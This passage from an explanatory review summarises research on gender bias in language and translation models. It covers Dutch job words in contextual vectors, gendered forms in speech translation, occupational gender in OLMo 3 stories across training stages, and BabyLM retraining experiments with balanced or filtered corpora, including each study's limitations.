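Many Dutch job words have a basic form, which can refer to anyone, and a feminine form with a special ending. Regrouping the results for the basic forms by type of job gives the share of vectors on the male side:

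| | Subject is a man | Subject is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly male jobs | 93% | 91% |
| Mostly female jobs | 40% | 40% |

The job made a large difference, and the subject made almost none. A feminine ending had a much stronger effect. With a female subject and a feminine ending, the vector fell on the female side 83% of the time for mostly male jobs and 97% of the time for mostly female ones.

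These percentages could miss smaller effects, because a vector can move towards the female side without crossing the boundary. The basic forms were also historically masculine, so the male default partly reflects Dutch grammar. The experiment shows that contextual vectors can keep a stereotype despite a clear cue in the sentence, but 26 million words is very little training text for a language model, and the result does not show that much larger models do the same.

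### Gendered words in speech translation

A model that simply copied the associations in its training text would use the more common gender for each word. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, tested this in systems that translate English speech into Spanish, French and Italian. "I have become a student" doesn't reveal the speaker's gender in English, but an Italian translation needs either "diventata" (feminine) or "diventato" (masculine). The researchers chose systems trained on one public dataset so they could count how often each form occurred in the training data.

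In their main system, between 86% and 92% of the feminine words it produced were the rarer form of that word in the training data. This sounds like strong evidence against copying, but the masculine form was more common for about 90% of all the words tested, so most feminine outputs were bound to be the rarer form. A better test is whether the system chose the feminine more often for words whose feminine form was more common. Conti and colleagues' counts give these shares of feminine outputs:

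| | Feminine more common in training | Masculine more common in training |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 24 of 46 (52%) | 173 of 394 (44%) |
| French | 22 of 38 (58%) | 130 of 317 (41%) |
| Italian | 12 of 25 (48%) | 140 of 332 (42%) |

The differences are fairly small, which supports the researchers' conclusion that the system had learned a general preference for masculine forms rather than the pattern of each word. When they removed the audio information, the system gave masculine forms an average probability of 0.74 to 0.81, compared with an average share of 0.68 to 0.71 in the training data.

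The speaker's voice often overrode this preference. With the audio, the main system chose the right form for 77% to 81% of feminine words. A second type of system relied less on the voice and was right for only 39% to 50%. Context can therefore correct a learned default, but how well depends on the model. A written sentence may also have a different effect from the voice tested here.

### Gender assumptions in OLMo 3

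The Allen Institute for AI published the training data for its OLMo 3 family of language models, as well as the models at each stage of training. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had the 7-billion-parameter version write 9,600 stories about people in 15 occupations without stating their gender. They used another model to identify the gender each story implied.

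OLMo 3 made the characters female more often than women's share of the US workforce would suggest, except in the most heavily male occupations. The tendency grew after the base model, the version that has only learned to predict text. The table gives the odds of a female character compared with those for the base model:

| Training stage | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 |
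| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 |
| Training on tasks with checkable answers | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 |

If the base model made half its characters female, an odds ratio of 3.14 would raise the share to 76%. Training shifted most jobs towards women, but stereotyped differences between jobs remained, and occupation still mattered more than the training stage. The odds of a female character were 8.2 times as high for secretaries as for artists, but only 0.006 times as high for carpenters as for artists.

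Gadhia and colleagues searched the 2.1 million fine-tuning examples for an explanation of the shift. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, which seems too small a difference to explain it. Most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men, which would suggest a shift in the opposite direction. Such counts also miss associations that come from shared contexts.

Part of the shift may come from a difference in prompts. The base model can't follow instructions, so the researchers gave it the opening of a first-person story to continue, but they instructed the later versions to write such a story. The first odds ratio therefore combines the effects of fine-tuning and of a different prompt. The later stages shared one kind of prompt, but their intervals overlap considerably.

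The fine-tuning data also can't explain why the base model's estimates of women's share were already above the workforce figures for nearly all of the 84 occupations the team considered. The cause must lie earlier, perhaps in the much larger pretraining corpus, which they did not analyse. They cite Thaler and colleagues (2026), who compared an earlier model, OLMo-7B, with its pretraining corpus and found that the base model amplified the corpus's associations between gender and occupation. That comparison links the model's behaviour to the corpus as a whole, not to particular documents.

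### Changing the text and retraining

The most direct way to test whether some part of the training text causes a bias is to change it and retrain the model. Retraining large models takes a lot of computing time, so Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, used small models related to BERT and trained on about 100 million words. Training one takes about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT. They measured bias by how often a model scored a stereotypical sentence higher than one that contradicted the stereotype.

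They first balanced the corpus by adding a gender-reversed copy of each sentence that contained a gendered word, which clearly reduced the bias. To check whether the extra text was responsible, they trained another model on a corpus with the same number of randomly duplicated sentences, and its bias fell only slightly. Repeating the balanced training from four random starting points gave similar results.

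In a second experiment, the researchers removed the roughly 3.4% of sentences that automatic classifiers labelled toxic or hateful. Bias fell significantly, and by more than when they removed the same number of other sentences. Having a language model rewrite the toxic sentences in neutral terms had surprisingly little effect. They suggest the rewriting may have introduced that model's own biases. Silva and colleagues had also found strong associations in neutral rewritings.

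These experiments provide better causal evidence than comparing word counts with a finished model. They also suggest that small models are a reasonable guide to BERT. When the team applied several existing debiasing methods to both, the changes in bias and language ability matched closely (a correlation of 0.98). Whether the same holds for large models that generate text is unknown.

The control for toxic sentences was imperfect, though. Toxic sentences probably mention social groups more often than other sentences do, so removing them may have reduced bias partly by removing mentions of those groups. A stricter control would remove non-toxic sentences that mention the same groups equally often.
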